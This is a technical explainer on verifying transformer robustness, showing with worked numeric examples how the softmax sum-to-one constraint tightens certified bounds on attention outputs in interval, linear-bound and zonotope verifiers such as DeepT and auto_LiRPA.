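# Using the sum-to-one constraint of softmax to bound attention weights in neural network verification

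## What the sum-to-one constraint adds to separate bounds on attention weights

In neural network verification, a program proves that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some set, instead of testing the network on examples. The statement is usually robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the prediction. The methods are mature for networks made of simple units. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, are harder to verify, largely because of attention, which lets each position of the input draw on the others.

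Attention computes weighted averages using weights from a softmax, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Verifiers have often computed separate lower and upper bounds for each weight, then combined them as though the weights could vary independently. This allows weights that sum to 0.6 or 1.5, which no softmax produces, so the resulting guarantee is weaker than necessary. The difference depends on the values that the weights multiply.

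### One attention row

A transformer handles its input as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and represents each token by a vector. An attention head, one of several attention units in a layer, multiplies each vector by learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. For one query, the head takes the dot product with every key and divides by the square root of the keys' dimension. The result is an attention score s_j for each key j. The softmax turns the scores of all n keys into attention weights:

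a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Every weight is positive because exponentials are positive, and the weights add up to one because each exponential is divided by their total. The sum-to-one constraint refers to these two facts together. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. An attention row consists of the scores, weights and weighted sum for one query.

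A proof seldom needs the whole output vector. It needs one number that depends linearly on it. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives the example of a head's direct contribution to a logit margin, the difference between the model's scores for two candidate next tokens. Projecting the value vector of key j onto the relevant direction gives a number c_j, the value coefficient, and the quantity to bound becomes

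c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + … + c_n a_n

This is a weighted average of the coefficients, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

### What a verifier proves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, define the problem for a two-class text classifier. An adversary may move the vectors of some words by at most ε. The aim is to find the minimum margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, over all inputs the adversary can produce. If that minimum is above zero, the prediction cannot change. Users often want the largest ε for which the proof still succeeds, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) treats this as a common extension of the problem.

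Computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for a small network whose only nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero, so Shi and colleagues compute a lower bound on it. A bound is sound if no admissible input can violate it. A sound lower bound above zero proves that the network is robust. If the bound is below zero, the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose, and as Ataei points out, a user cannot tell which. Such methods are called incomplete. According to *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024), they never verify an unsafe input but may fail to verify a safe one. Tighter bounds reduce these failures.

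Incomplete methods use relaxations, which replace the true set of an operation's input-output pairs with a larger set that has a simpler shape. Any bound that holds on the larger set also holds on the true one, so it is sound, but the network may never produce the worst case on the larger set. The difference between the certified bound and the true worst case is called the gap.

Linear bound propagation, one of the two kinds of relaxation that matter most for attention, bounds the output of each operation above and below by linear functions of earlier quantities. To bound a margin, a verifier such as DeepPoly starts from the last layer, substitutes the linear functions of the layer before, and repeats this until the bound depends only on the network's input. The worst case of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to compute. Shao and colleagues note that CROWN, another verifier,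 is algorithmically equivalent to DeepPoly.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of a list of directions by any amount between −1 and 1. These amounts are called noise symbols, and several quantities can share one. If x = 1 + e and y = 1 − e, then x and y each range over [0, 2], but x + y is always 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, so it gives [0, 4] for the sum. Softmax outputs are similarly dependent, since one can rise only if others fall. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) finds that precision is lost when interval arithmetic subtracts one softmax output from another, and represents the outputs with shared symbols to avoid this.

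### The range of a single weight

A verifier has to bound the attention scores before it reaches the softmax. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) notes that the verifier often has only an interval [ℓ_j, u_j] for each score, and describes a simple way to compute one. A score is a sum of products of query entries and key entries. For each product, the verifier multiplies the ends of the two entries' intervals in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. It then sums the smallest results for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound, and rescales both.

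The score box is the set of all score vectors in which each score lies in its own interval. It usually contains vectors that the network cannot produce, because all the scores in a row share one query and so do not vary independently. A box cannot represent that dependence. In what follows, "exact" therefore means exact for the box, which is a weaker claim than exact for the network.

The tightest interval for one weight over a score box has a closed form. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(s_j) gives

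a_j = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠j} exp(s_k − s_j))

where the sum runs over all the other keys. Raising s_j shrinks every term of the sum and so raises the weight. Raising any other score does the opposite. The weight is therefore smallest when its own score sits at the bottom of its interval and all the others sit at the top, and largest in the reverse case:

lower end = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠j} exp(u_k − ℓ_j))

upper end = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠j} exp(ℓ_k − u_j))

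Both cases are corners of the score box, so score vectors in the box attain both ends of the weight interval, and no narrower interval would be sound. Ataei proves this as a lemma. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas in a slightly more general form, using intervals for the differences s_k − s_j instead of the ends of the box. This form can give a narrower weight interval when a verifier has extra information about the scores. For example, if two scores are known to rise and fall together, their difference varies little.

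Let Δ be the width of the widest score interval. Ataei also shows that each weight stays within a factor of exp(Δ) of its value at the midpoint scores, and that the widths of the weight intervals sum to at most exp(Δ) − exp(−Δ), however many keys there are.

### A running example

If three keys each have a score in [0, ln 2], the exponentials of those scores lie in [1, 2]. A weight is smallest when its own exponential is 1 and the other two are 2, which gives 1/5. It is largest when its own exponential is 2 and the other two are 1, which gives 2/4. Each weight therefore lies in [0.2, 0.5].

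Suppose three attention weights each have exact bounds of 0.2 and 0.5, and their value coefficients are 10, 11 and 12. A verifier that treats the weights as independent sets them all to 0.2 for the lower bound and to 0.5 for the upper bound. The coefficients add up to 33, so it obtains [6.6, 16.5], which is sound but loose. Because softmax weights sum to one, the weighted sum is an average of 10, 11 and 12 and must lie in [10, 12] whatever the scores are. The sum-to-one constraint alone therefore gives a much tighter range here than the three exact weight intervals do without it.

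Using the intervals and the constraint together is better still. The problem is now to minimise 10a_1 + 11a_2 + 12a_3 with each weight in [0.2, 0.5] and a total of one. It is a small linear program, and a greedy rule solves it:

1. Put every weight at its lower end. This uses 0.6 of the total and leaves 0.4 to hand out.
2. Fill the cheapest key first. The key with coefficient 10 takes 0.3 and reaches its upper end of 0.5.
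3. Give what is left to the next cheapest. The key with coefficient 11 takes the last 0.1 and ends at 0.3, while the key with coefficient 12 stays at 0.2.

The minimum is 5 + 3.3 + 2.4 = 10.7. Filling the key with the largest coefficient first gives the maximum, 6 + 3.3 + 2 = 11.3. The rule always works because any assignment with a total below the rule's minimum would have to leave one key below its upper bound while a key with a larger coefficient was above its lower bound. Moving a little weight from the second key to the first would reduce the total further, so that assignment could not be the minimum.

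The difference between lower bounds of 6.6 and 10.7 can decide whether a proof succeeds. If the rest of the network contributes at least −10.5 to the margin, treating the weights as independent gives a certified margin of −3.9, which is inconclusive. Adding the sum-to-one constraint raises the certified margin to 0.2, which proves that the prediction cannot change.

The greedy rule takes little more computation than sorting the coefficients. Ataei uses a version of it on its own as a certificate and reports that it handles a million keys in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals and the largest possible value of each key are known. Ataei's version also limits how far the weights may move in total from their values at the midpoint scores. In the example, those values are three equal weights and the limit is half of ln 2, about 0.347. The greedy solution is 0.333 away from the equal weights,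 so the limit does not change the solution.

The interval [10.7, 11.3] is still a relaxation, because the linear program allows weights that softmax cannot produce from scores in the box. For example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy every condition in the program, but the first is 2.5 times the third, and two exponentials between 1 and 2 cannot differ by more than a factor of two. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi showed in May 2026 how to compute the exact range over the score box, which is [10.75, 11.25] here.

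### Cancelling an offset common to all values

Most of the improvement from [6.6, 16.5] to [10.7, 11.3] arises because the coefficients 10, 11 and 12 are all far from zero. Subtracting 10 from each gives 0, 1 and 2. Because the weights sum to one, this lowers the true quantity by exactly 10 and changes nothing else about the problem. Treating the weights as independent then gives [0.6, 1.5], and the greedy bound gives [0.7, 1.3]. The constraint still reduces the width from 0.9 to 0.6, compared with a reduction from 9.9 to 0.6 before the subtraction.

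| Value coefficients | Independent weights | Weight intervals with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | [6.6, 16.5] | [10.7, 11.3] |
| 0, 1, 2 | [0.6, 1.5] | [0.7, 1.3] |
| −1, 0, 1 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−0.3, 0.3] |

A verifier that ignores the constraint lets the total weight range from 0.6 to 1.5, although the true total is always one. Multiplying the shared offset of 10 by this range adds 10 times 0.9, or 9, to the width of the interval. The factor 0.9 is the sum of the widths of the three weight intervals, which Ataei bounds by exp(Δ) − exp(−Δ). For a fixed score width, the extra width from a given offset is therefore bounded, however many keys there are. It still grows in proportion to the offset, even though the offset carries no information about which key matters.

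Many transformers create such an offset by adding the same learned bias to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias contributes a fixed amount to the weighted sum, whatever the individual weights are. A verifier that bounds each weight independently treats that amount as uncertain.

The last row of the table takes the argument one step further. With the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, independent weights already give [−0.3, 0.3], and adding 11 back yields exactly [10.7, 11.3]. This is no accident of the numbers. For any number m, the constraint allows the rewriting

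c_1 a_1 + … + c_n a_n = m + (c_1 − m) a_1 + … + (c_n − m) a_n

and a verifier may then treat the weights on the right as independent. Every choice of m gives a sound interval. In the example m = 0 gives [6.6, 16.5], m = 10 gives [10.6, 11.5] and m = 11 gives [10.7, 11.3]. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice of m always reproduces the greedy bound, and a suitable m is the coefficient of the key that the greedy rule leaves partly filled. The lower and the upper end may call for different choices.

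Once the weight intervals are exact, the constraint improves a bound of this kind only by allowing the values to be measured from a well-chosen zero point. In the example, the interval shrinks by 9.3, of which 9.0 comes from a rough zero point at 10 and the other 0.3 from moving it to 11. The constraint may not tighten the bound at all if a head's value coefficients already straddle zero evenly, but if they are all large and close together, almost all the width of the independent bound comes from ignoring the constraint.

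Ataei uses the same cancellation to bound the error of the greedy certificate. The entries of the difference between two weight vectors sum to zero, so subtracting the midpoint of the values' range from every value doesn't change the error. The error bound therefore scales with half the width of that range rather than with the absolute size of the values.

Ataei's experiments on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, cover all 144 attention heads with five prompts each. One method tested, interval bound propagation, passes a plain interval from each operation to the next. With the query held fixed, its median gap at the smallest perturbation was 5.7 times the whole range over which a head's output could really move. At the largest perturbation it was 16.8 times that range. Bounds that wide are useless. The greedy certificate had median gaps of 0.172 and 0.215 of the range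 on the same heads. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sum-to-one constraint, because interval bound propagation also loses information on the way from the tokens to the scores. It does show that weight intervals are useful in a trained model when a method combines them properly.

### Single weights and combinations of weights

The sum-to-one constraint does not narrow the individual weight intervals if they are already exact, even though large values for some weights force the others to be small. Some score vector in the box attains the lower end of the interval for a_j. Its softmax weights sum to one, and every other weight lies inside its own interval, so the constraint cannot rule out that lower end. The same argument applies to the upper end.

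In the example, exponentials of 1, 2 and 2 give the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, while exponentials of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Both sets add up to one. Given the bounds on the other two weights, the constraint implies only that a_1 is at most 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 and at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is weaker than the bounds the verifier already had.

The sum-to-one constraint can tighten bounds on combinations of weights. Independent intervals give [0.4, 1] for a_1 + a_2, but the constraint makes this sum equal to 1 − a_3, which gives the exact range [0.5, 0.8]. The constraint does not tighten the independent bounds of [−0.3, 0.3] on the difference a_1 − a_2, because the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 meet every condition and reach the upper end. The coefficients of the difference are 1, −1 and 0, which are already centred on zero, so there is no offset for the constraint to cancel. The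 true range over the input box is [−0.25, 0.25], and obtaining it requires using relations between the softmax outputs other than their sum.

The sum-to-one constraint does tighten the interval for a single weight when the intervals are loose to begin with. This can happen in practice because verifiers often bound the softmax in several relaxed steps instead of using the closed form. Suppose such a procedure returns [0.2, 0.7] for the first weight and [0.2, 0.5] for the other two. The constraint lowers the first weight's upper bound from 0.7 to 0.6. The closed form would have given 0.5, so the constraint removes only part of the looseness, and computing the exact interval in the first place is simpler and better.

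### What nonnegativity does

The other half of the constraint, that no weight is negative, has a separate job. So far the value coefficients were fixed numbers. In a real network the values depend on the input just as the scores do, and a verifier has only a lower bound for each of them. Call it c_j^L, so that c_j^L ≤ c_j for every admissible input. Multiplying both sides by a nonnegative weight preserves the direction of the inequality:

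a_j c_j^L ≤ a_j c_j

Summing this over the keys shows that the weighted sum of the lower bounds never exceeds the true weighted sum. The verifier can then treat the lower bounds as fixed coefficients and minimise over the weights alone. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove their verifier sound this way, and the step does not use the fact that the weights sum to one.

This step is valid as long as the weights are nonnegative, and softmax weights always are. With a weight of −0.1, the inequality 10 ≤ 12 would become −1 ≥ −1.2, so the supposed lower bound would lie above the true value. Adding nonnegativity as a constraint does not tighten the closed-form intervals, because their lower ends are already positive.

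If each coefficient in the running example is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, the verifier can use 9.9, 10.9 and 11.9 for the lower bound and 10.1, 11.1 and 12.1 for the upper bound, because the weights are nonnegative. The greedy rule then returns [10.6, 11.4]. Shifting every coefficient by 0.1 moves each end of the interval by exactly 0.1 because the weights sum to one.

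## To 2020: verifiers that bounded each attention weight on its own

Shi and colleagues presented the first robustness verifier for transformers in 2020. Attention raised two difficulties that had not arisen in verifying simpler networks. It multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the input, whereas an ordinary activation function acts on one number at a time. The output at each position also depends on the other positions, so changing one word affects the outputs at other positions. On sentiment analysis, the verifier's certified bounds were significantly tighter than those from interval bound propagation and consistently reflected how important different words were.

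According to Wei and colleagues, Shi and colleagues' method did not use the sum-to-one constraint. It bounded the softmax through a series of simpler operations, and the relation between the weights weakened over those steps.

### Softmax in four steps

Finding good linear bounds for the softmax directly is awkward, because each weight depends on all n scores. Shi and colleagues instead split the softmax into operations with one or two inputs. Write z_j for exp(s_j), q for the sum of all the z_j, and r for 1/q. A verifier then proceeds as follows:

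1. Bound each exponential z_j by linear functions of its score.
2. Add the exponentials to get q. Addition is already linear, so this step loses nothing.
3. Bound the reciprocal r by linear functions of q.
4. Bound each product a_j = z_j r by linear functions of z_j and r.

The exponential curves upwards, so over a score interval [ℓ, u] the straight line joining its end points (the chord) lies above it, and any tangent lies below it. The tangent at a point t is exp(t)(s − t + 1), which is positive over the whole interval only if t is less than ℓ + 1. A verifier must keep t below that limit, because if the lower bound on the sum of exponentials reached zero, the reciprocal would have no upper bound.

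With scores in [0, ln 2], as in the running example, the chord is 1 + s/ln 2. The tangent at the midpoint equals 0.92 at s = 0, where the exponential is 1. Both lines stay within 0.1 of the curve over the whole interval, so the first step adds little error.

The reciprocal also curves upwards for positive q, so the same construction works. Here q lies between 3 and 6, so the chord is 1/2 − q/18. A good tangent touches the curve at the square root of 18, about 4.24, and equals 0.471 − q/18. The two lines are parallel and less than 0.03 apart.

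The product is different because both of its factors vary. A standard way to bound it starts from two differences that cannot be negative. Since z_j is at least 1 and r is at least 1/6, the product (z_j − 1)(r − 1/6) is at least zero. Multiplying out gives a lower bound that is linear in both variables:

z_j r ≥ z_j/6 + r − 1/6

Since r is at most 1/3, the product (z_j − 1)(1/3 − r) is also at least zero, which gives the upper bound z_j r ≤ z_j/3 + r − 1/3. Later verifiers avoid this multiplication by dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(s_j).

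### Where the link between the weights is lost

The loss is easiest to see with plain intervals instead of linear functions. Each exponential z_j lies in [1, 2], so their sum lies in [3, 6] and its reciprocal r in [1/6, 1/3]. Multiplying the intervals for z_j and r gives every weight the interval [0.167, 0.667]. With value coefficients 10, 11 and 12, which add up to 33, the output lies in [5.5, 22].

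The exact interval for each weight is [0.2, 0.5], so the four steps have already widened the individual intervals. A weight of 2/3 would require its own exponential to be 2 while the sum is 3, but the sum is 3 only when all three exponentials are 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats z_j and q as unrelated, although z_j is one of the terms of q.

The third step loses the relation between the weights. The weights sum to one because r times (z_1 + z_2 + z_3) is always 1. Once the verifier replaces r with a free number in [1/6, 1/3], that equation no longer holds, and the total weight can be anything from 0.5 to 2. Using the same r for all three weights would not fix this, because the lower end of 5.5 already uses r = 1/6 for every weight, with every exponential at 1, and the upper end of 22 already uses r = 1/3 for every weight, with every exponential at 2.

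The effect grows quickly with the width of the score intervals. If all n keys have the same score interval of width Δ, plain intervals allow a total weight anywhere from exp(−Δ) to exp(Δ), whatever n is. At a width of 2, this range is 0.14 to 7.4. An offset of 10 common to all the value coefficients should contribute exactly 10, but these bounds allow it to contribute anything from 1.4 to 74. The upper bound on a single weight can also exceed 1. With two keys and score intervals of width 1, it is 1.36.

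Adding the sum-to-one constraint is enough to make the example work, even with these loose intervals unchanged. With all three weights at their lower bound of 1/6, they add up to half of the total. To find the minimum, the greedy rule gives the other half to the key with coefficient 10, which raises its weight to the upper bound of 2/3. The output is then 6.67 + 1.83 + 2 = 10.5. To find the maximum, the rule gives that half to the key with the largest coefficient instead, and the output is 11.5.

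The constraint shrinks the range from [5.5, 22] to [10.5, 11.5] without changing any of the three weight intervals. It caps each weight at 1 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 2/3, which was already the weight's upper bound. Without the constraint, even exact weight intervals gave a wider range of [6.6, 16.5].

### How much linear bounds preserve

Shi and colleagues propagated linear functions, so their method was not as weak as plain intervals make it look. A linear function includes the earlier quantities that a bound depends on, which preserves some of the dependence between the weights.

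To see how much, take the intervals above for z_j, q and r, and use them only to choose the linear functions. Multiplying the lower bound on each product by its coefficient and adding up gives

(10z_1 + 11z_2 + 12z_3)/6 + 33r − 5.5

The next substitution replaces r with its tangent, 0.471 − q/18. Since q is the sum of the exponentials, this subtracts 33/18, or 11/6, from the coefficient of each z_j. Nearly everything cancels:

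−z_1/6 + z_3/6 + 10.06

The lowest value of this expression, with the chord for z_1 and the tangent for z_3, is 9.88. That is much better than 5.5 and not far below the 10.5 that the constraint gives with loose intervals.

The upper bound is looser. The same substitutions leave positive coefficients of 1.5, 1.83 and 2.17 on the three exponentials, and the maximum is 16.5. Part of the looseness comes from the linear function chosen to bound the product. A second valid upper bound follows from (2 − z_j)(r − 1/6) ≥ 0, and averaging the two lowers the maximum to about 14.0. The certified range still extends well past 12, the largest value coefficient, which no weighted average can exceed.

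| Treatment of the three weights | Total weight allowed | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals, step by step | 0.5 to 2 | [5.5, 22] |
| Linear bounds, step by step | 0.91 to 1.5 | [9.88, 16.5] |
| Exact weight intervals, no constraint | 0.6 to 1.5 | [6.6, 16.5] |
| Plain intervals with the constraint | exactly 1 | [10.5, 11.5] |

The second row uses the first pair of bounds on the product. The result is lopsided because, as the middle column shows, the linear functions keep the total weight from falling much below one but let it rise to 1.5. How well they preserve the total therefore depends on which linear functions are chosen and on the widths of the intervals used to derive them, whereas the constraint holds the total at one in every case.

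### The same treatment in a general library

Shi and colleagues derived their bounds by hand for one architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) aimed to remove this manual work in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their software, auto_LiRPA, represents a network as a graph of elementary operations and composes linear bounds through it automatically, much as deep learning software computes gradients. Each type of operation has a rule that turns bounds on its inputs into bounds on its output, or the reverse.

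Xu and colleagues took these rules from earlier work, including that of Shi and colleagues, and focused on the computational graph. They sort the rules into those for linear operations, nonlinear functions of one variable, and nonlinear functions of two variables, such as multiplication and division. A softmax built from these operations is bounded one step at a time, as described above. Because each rule covers a single operation, no rule for an exponential or a division can capture the sum-to-one constraint, which is a property of the whole softmax. The auto_LiRPA documentation still presents the library as a generalisation of linear bound propagation to arbitrary graphs, with CROWN and DeepPoly as its examples.

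The library has several modes. Forward mode carries linear functions of the input through the network towards the output. Backward mode substitutes from the output, as DeepPoly does, but it needs an interval for the inputs of every nonlinear operation before it can choose linear functions there. Backward substitution is too slow to compute all those intervals for large graphs, so the library can take them from interval bound propagation or forward mode. The linear calculation in the running example used the faster method of computing plain intervals first and then substituting. On a toy network with two hidden layers, Xu and colleagues obtain an output range of [−56, 32] from intervals alone and [−42, 24.28] from backward mode.

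The difference was far larger on a real transformer. Xu and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and let an adversary replace up to six words with synonyms. They measured verified accuracy, the share of test sentences for which the verifier proves that the model answers correctly under every permitted replacement. With ordinary training, the model classified 82.0% of unaltered sentences correctly. Against a single replacement, interval bound propagation verified 0.6% of sentences, forward mode 60.6%, and forward mode followed by a backward pass 65.0%. Against six replacements, the combined method verified 38.7% and interval bound propagation 0.6%.

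Training the model for good certified bounds nearly closed this gap. After training against six replacements with interval bound propagation, plain intervals verified 76.6% of sentences at six replacements, averaged over five training runs. Training and verifying with intervals followed by a backward pass gave 77.4%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to about 78.5% in both cases. These figures are for whole networks and do not isolate the softmax, but they suggest that the choice of relaxation matters most for models not trained for verification.

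### When only one probability matters

Bounding each softmax output separately loses no precision if the property to be proved concerns only one output. Such properties are common at the end of a classifier, where a softmax turns class scores into probabilities.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein studied inputs that belong to none of a network's classes. Networks are often highly confident on such inputs, which is a problem for any system that should refer unfamiliar cases to a person. Bitterwolf et al. wanted to guarantee low confidence on an unfamiliar image and on every image that differs from it by at most a fixed amount at each pixel.

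They used interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the highest class probability over all these images, and trained the network to make that bound small. Wei and colleagues point out that the formula for this bound is the same as the closed-form upper bound on an attention weight, given the same bounds on the differences between class scores. With three classes and scores in [0, ln 2], the bound is 0.5, whereas multiplying an interval for the exponential by an interval for the reciprocal of the sum of exponentials gives 0.667.

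The closed form is exact over a score box, so the largest of these upper bounds is also an exact upper bound on the highest probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained useful guarantees even for kinds of data that the network had not seen during training, with little loss in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also bounded a single quantity at the output, to reduce the computation needed for certified training. The usual training loss is the logarithm of S, where S is one divided by the probability of the correct class. S is a sum of exponentials of the margins between the correct class and the others. Earlier methods bounded every margin and then inserted the results into the loss, so their computation grew with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues removed that growth by applying linear bounds to S directly. They also proved that, given the same intervals for the margins, the resulting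 bound on the loss is never looser than the earlier one. Bounding the sum as a whole can give a tighter bound because the margins all depend on the same input and need not reach their worst values together.

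## 2021: DeepT imposes the constraint on a zonotope

Zonotopes suit attention weights because quantities that share a noise symbol stay linked when a verifier adds or subtracts them. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier built on an extended kind of zonotope. DeepT uses abstract interpretation, enclosing all the values a layer can produce in one set with a simple shape and computing the next layer's set from it. According to Wei and colleagues, DeepT enforces the sum-to-one constraint explicitly.

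### Multi-norm zonotopes

In an ordinary zonotope, each noise symbol varies independently between −1 and 1. This fits an adversary who may change each entry of a word's vector by at most ε. Many robustness problems instead limit the length of the whole change (its ℓ2 norm) or the sum of the absolute changes (its ℓ1 norm). An ordinary zonotope can handle an ℓ2 limit only by enclosing the ball of allowed changes in a larger set, such as a box, so the verification also includes changes that the problem doesn't allow. In 128 dimensions, the corners of that box are 11.3 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

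Bonaert and colleagues designed the multi-norm zonotope for these cases. Besides the ordinary, independent noise symbols, it has a group of symbols with a joint limit. For example, the maximum of 0.3e_1 + 0.4e_2 is 0.7 if the two symbols are independent, 0.5 if their squares add up to at most one, and 0.4 if their absolute values do. Adding and scaling remain exact for both kinds of symbol. The worked examples below use ordinary symbols because the sum-to-one constraint acts the same way on either kind of zonotope.

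### Softmax without a product

DeepT starts from the form of the softmax that also gives the exact weight intervals:

a_j = 1 / (exp(s_1 − s_j) + … + exp(s_n − s_j))

A verifier can evaluate it by subtracting scores, taking exponentials, adding them and taking the reciprocal of the sum. Wei and colleagues point out that this avoids the multiplication in Shi and colleagues' last step.

Multiplication is costly for a zonotope because it creates products of noise symbols. For example,

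(1 + 0.2e_1)(2 + 0.1e_2) = 2 + 0.4e_1 + 0.1e_2 + 0.02e_1e_2

and the last term is not linear. A verifier can replace e_1e_2 with a new symbol that also lies between −1 and 1, but it then loses the connection to e_1 and e_2. In the running example, where an exponential lies in [1, 2] and the reciprocal in [1/6, 1/3], the corresponding term can reach 0.5 × 0.083, or about 0.04. That is a sizeable error for a weight between 0.2 and 0.5.

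Subtracting the scores also cancels any uncertainty they share. If a row has two keys, both with the score 3 + e, their difference is exactly zero and each weight is exactly 1/2, whatever the value of e. In the older form, with e between −1 and 1, the verifier has to enclose exp(3 + e), which ranges from 7.4 to 54.6, and preserve most of the dependence between numerator and denominator through two approximations. However, the new form needs n(n − 1) exponentials for a row of n keys, instead of n.

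### Enclosing the exponential and the reciprocal

Over an interval [l, u], a zonotope can enclose the exponential between two parallel lines. The verifier writes

exp(x) = λx + μ + βf

where λ is the slope of both lines, f is a new noise symbol, and β is half the vertical distance between the lines. The natural choice for λ is the slope of the chord. The chord is then the upper line, and the lower line is the tangent parallel to it. Wei and colleagues credit DeepT with this choice, which minimises the area between the two lines.

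In the running example, every score lies in [0, ln 2], so the difference between two scores lies in [−ln 2, ln 2]. On that interval, the enclosure is 1.12 + 1.08x, with an error of at most 0.13 in either direction.

Over a wide interval, the parallel tangent can fall below zero. On [−2, 2], for example, its value at the left end is −2.89. To prevent this, the verifier has to keep the tangent point no further right than l + 1, as in linear bound propagation. The limit applies once the interval is wider than about 1.75, and a difference of two scores can be that wide when each score's range is only 0.88 wide.

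Keeping the lower bound positive reduces precision. On [−2, 2] the tangent point moves to −1, and the lower line is exactly zero at the left end. DeepT keeps the lines parallel, so the upper line has the same flatter slope but must still stay above the curve at the right end, which increases the distance between the lines from 3.03 to 5.92. Linear bound propagation can use two different slopes, as Shi and colleagues did and as Wei and colleagues do in their account of the linear bounds. With the chord kept as the upper line, the average distance on this interval stays at 3.03.

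The reciprocal needs a similar limit. If the largest possible denominator is more than four times the smallest, the tangent parallel to the chord falls below zero and allows a negative weight. Wei and colleagues prevent this by placing the tangent point no lower than half the largest denominator. In this form, the term exp(s_j − s_j) equals one and the other terms are nonnegative, so the denominator is at least one and the reciprocal is always defined.

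### The constraint before any refinement

Write the three scores of the running example as 0.347 + 0.347e_j, with one noise symbol for each key. The denominator for the first weight lies between 2 and 5. Enclosing the two exponentials and then the reciprocal over that range gives

a_1 = 0.342 + 0.075e_1 − 0.0375e_2 − 0.0375e_3 + 0.059h_1

The symbol h_1 combines three approximation errors, two from the exponentials and one from the reciprocal. Merging them loses nothing here, because none of the three appears in any other weight. Exchanging the keys gives the expressions for a_2 and a_3.

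When the verifier adds the three weights, the score symbols cancel. The symbol e_1 enters a_1 with 0.075 and each of the other two with −0.0375, and the same holds for e_2 and e_3. What remains is

a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1.025 + 0.059(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)

which ranges from 0.85 to 1.20. Separate intervals allowed totals from 0.6 to 1.5 even though each interval was exact. The zonotope therefore does better on the total, although its interval for a single weight, [0.13, 0.55], is wider than the exact [0.2, 0.5].

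The score symbols cancel completely here because the keys are interchangeable. If the keys have different score ranges, the verifier uses different slopes for each weight, and some of the score symbols remain in the total.

With value coefficients 10, 11 and 12, the output range is [9.10, 13.45]. The score symbols contribute only 0.225 to each side. Nearly all the rest comes from the three errors, each multiplied by a coefficient of 10 or more. A weighted average of 10, 11 and 12 must lie between 10 and 12, so imposing the constraint can still tighten the range.

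### Adding a multiple of zero

Define the residual

r = 1 − (a_1 + … + a_n)

using the zonotope's expressions for the weights. For every admissible input, some setting of the noise symbols reproduces all the true weights at once, and at that setting r is zero. The verifier can therefore add any multiple of r to any weight without excluding a true point. Settings at which r is not zero correspond to weights that no softmax produces, and the verifier may move or discard them.

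A case with two weights shows the effect:

y_1 = 0.5 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2

y_2 = 0.5 − 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_3

The weights sum to 1 + 0.1e_2 + 0.1e_3, so the constraint requires e_3 = −e_2. With value coefficients 10 and 11, the output is

10y_1 + 11y_2 = 10.5 − 0.2e_1 + e_2 + 1.1e_3

If the noise symbols are independent, the expression ranges over [8.2, 12.8]. Replacing e_3 with −e_2 gives 10.5 − 0.2e_1 − 0.1e_2, which ranges over [10.2, 10.8], so the width drops from 4.6 to 0.6.

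Adding the residual to y_2 has the same result. The residual r is −0.1e_2 − 0.1e_3, so y_2 + r equals 0.5 − 0.2e_1 − 0.1e_2, which is 1 − y_1. The e_3 term cancels, and the two weights add up to one at every point of the new zonotope.

The interval for y_1 stays at [0.2, 0.8] because the constraint still allows the values of e_1 and e_2 that give each endpoint. Adding t times the residual to y_1 changes the coefficient of e_2 to 0.1(1 − t) and introduces e_3 with coefficient −0.1t. For any t between 0 and 1, the absolute values of these two coefficients still add up to 0.1.

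The constraint does tighten the bounds on a single weight if that weight's approximation error is large compared with the errors of the others. Suppose y_1 = 0.5 + 0.1e_1 + 0.2e_2 and y_2 = 0.5 − 0.1e_1 + 0.05e_3. The initial interval for y_1 is [0.2, 0.8]. Adding the whole residual to y_1 replaces it with 1 − y_2 = 0.5 + 0.1e_1 − 0.05e_3, which lies in [0.35, 0.65].

### Choosing the multiples

This construction works for any zonotope and any linear equation that the true points satisfy. A verifier such as DeepT also needs a rule for which weights to change, in what order, and by which multiple of r. A multiple that is good for one purpose can be useless for another.

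The verifier can choose the multiple t to make the interval for a weight as narrow as possible. The interval's half-width is the sum of the absolute values of the weight's coefficients. As t changes, each absolute value traces a V shape, so their sum is convex and piecewise linear, with a minimum at a value of t that makes one symbol's coefficient zero. To find it, the verifier can sort the values of t that make each symbol's coefficient zero and take their weighted median, where each value counts in proportion to the size of that symbol's coefficient in r. This takes about as much computation as sorting the noise symbols once for each weight.

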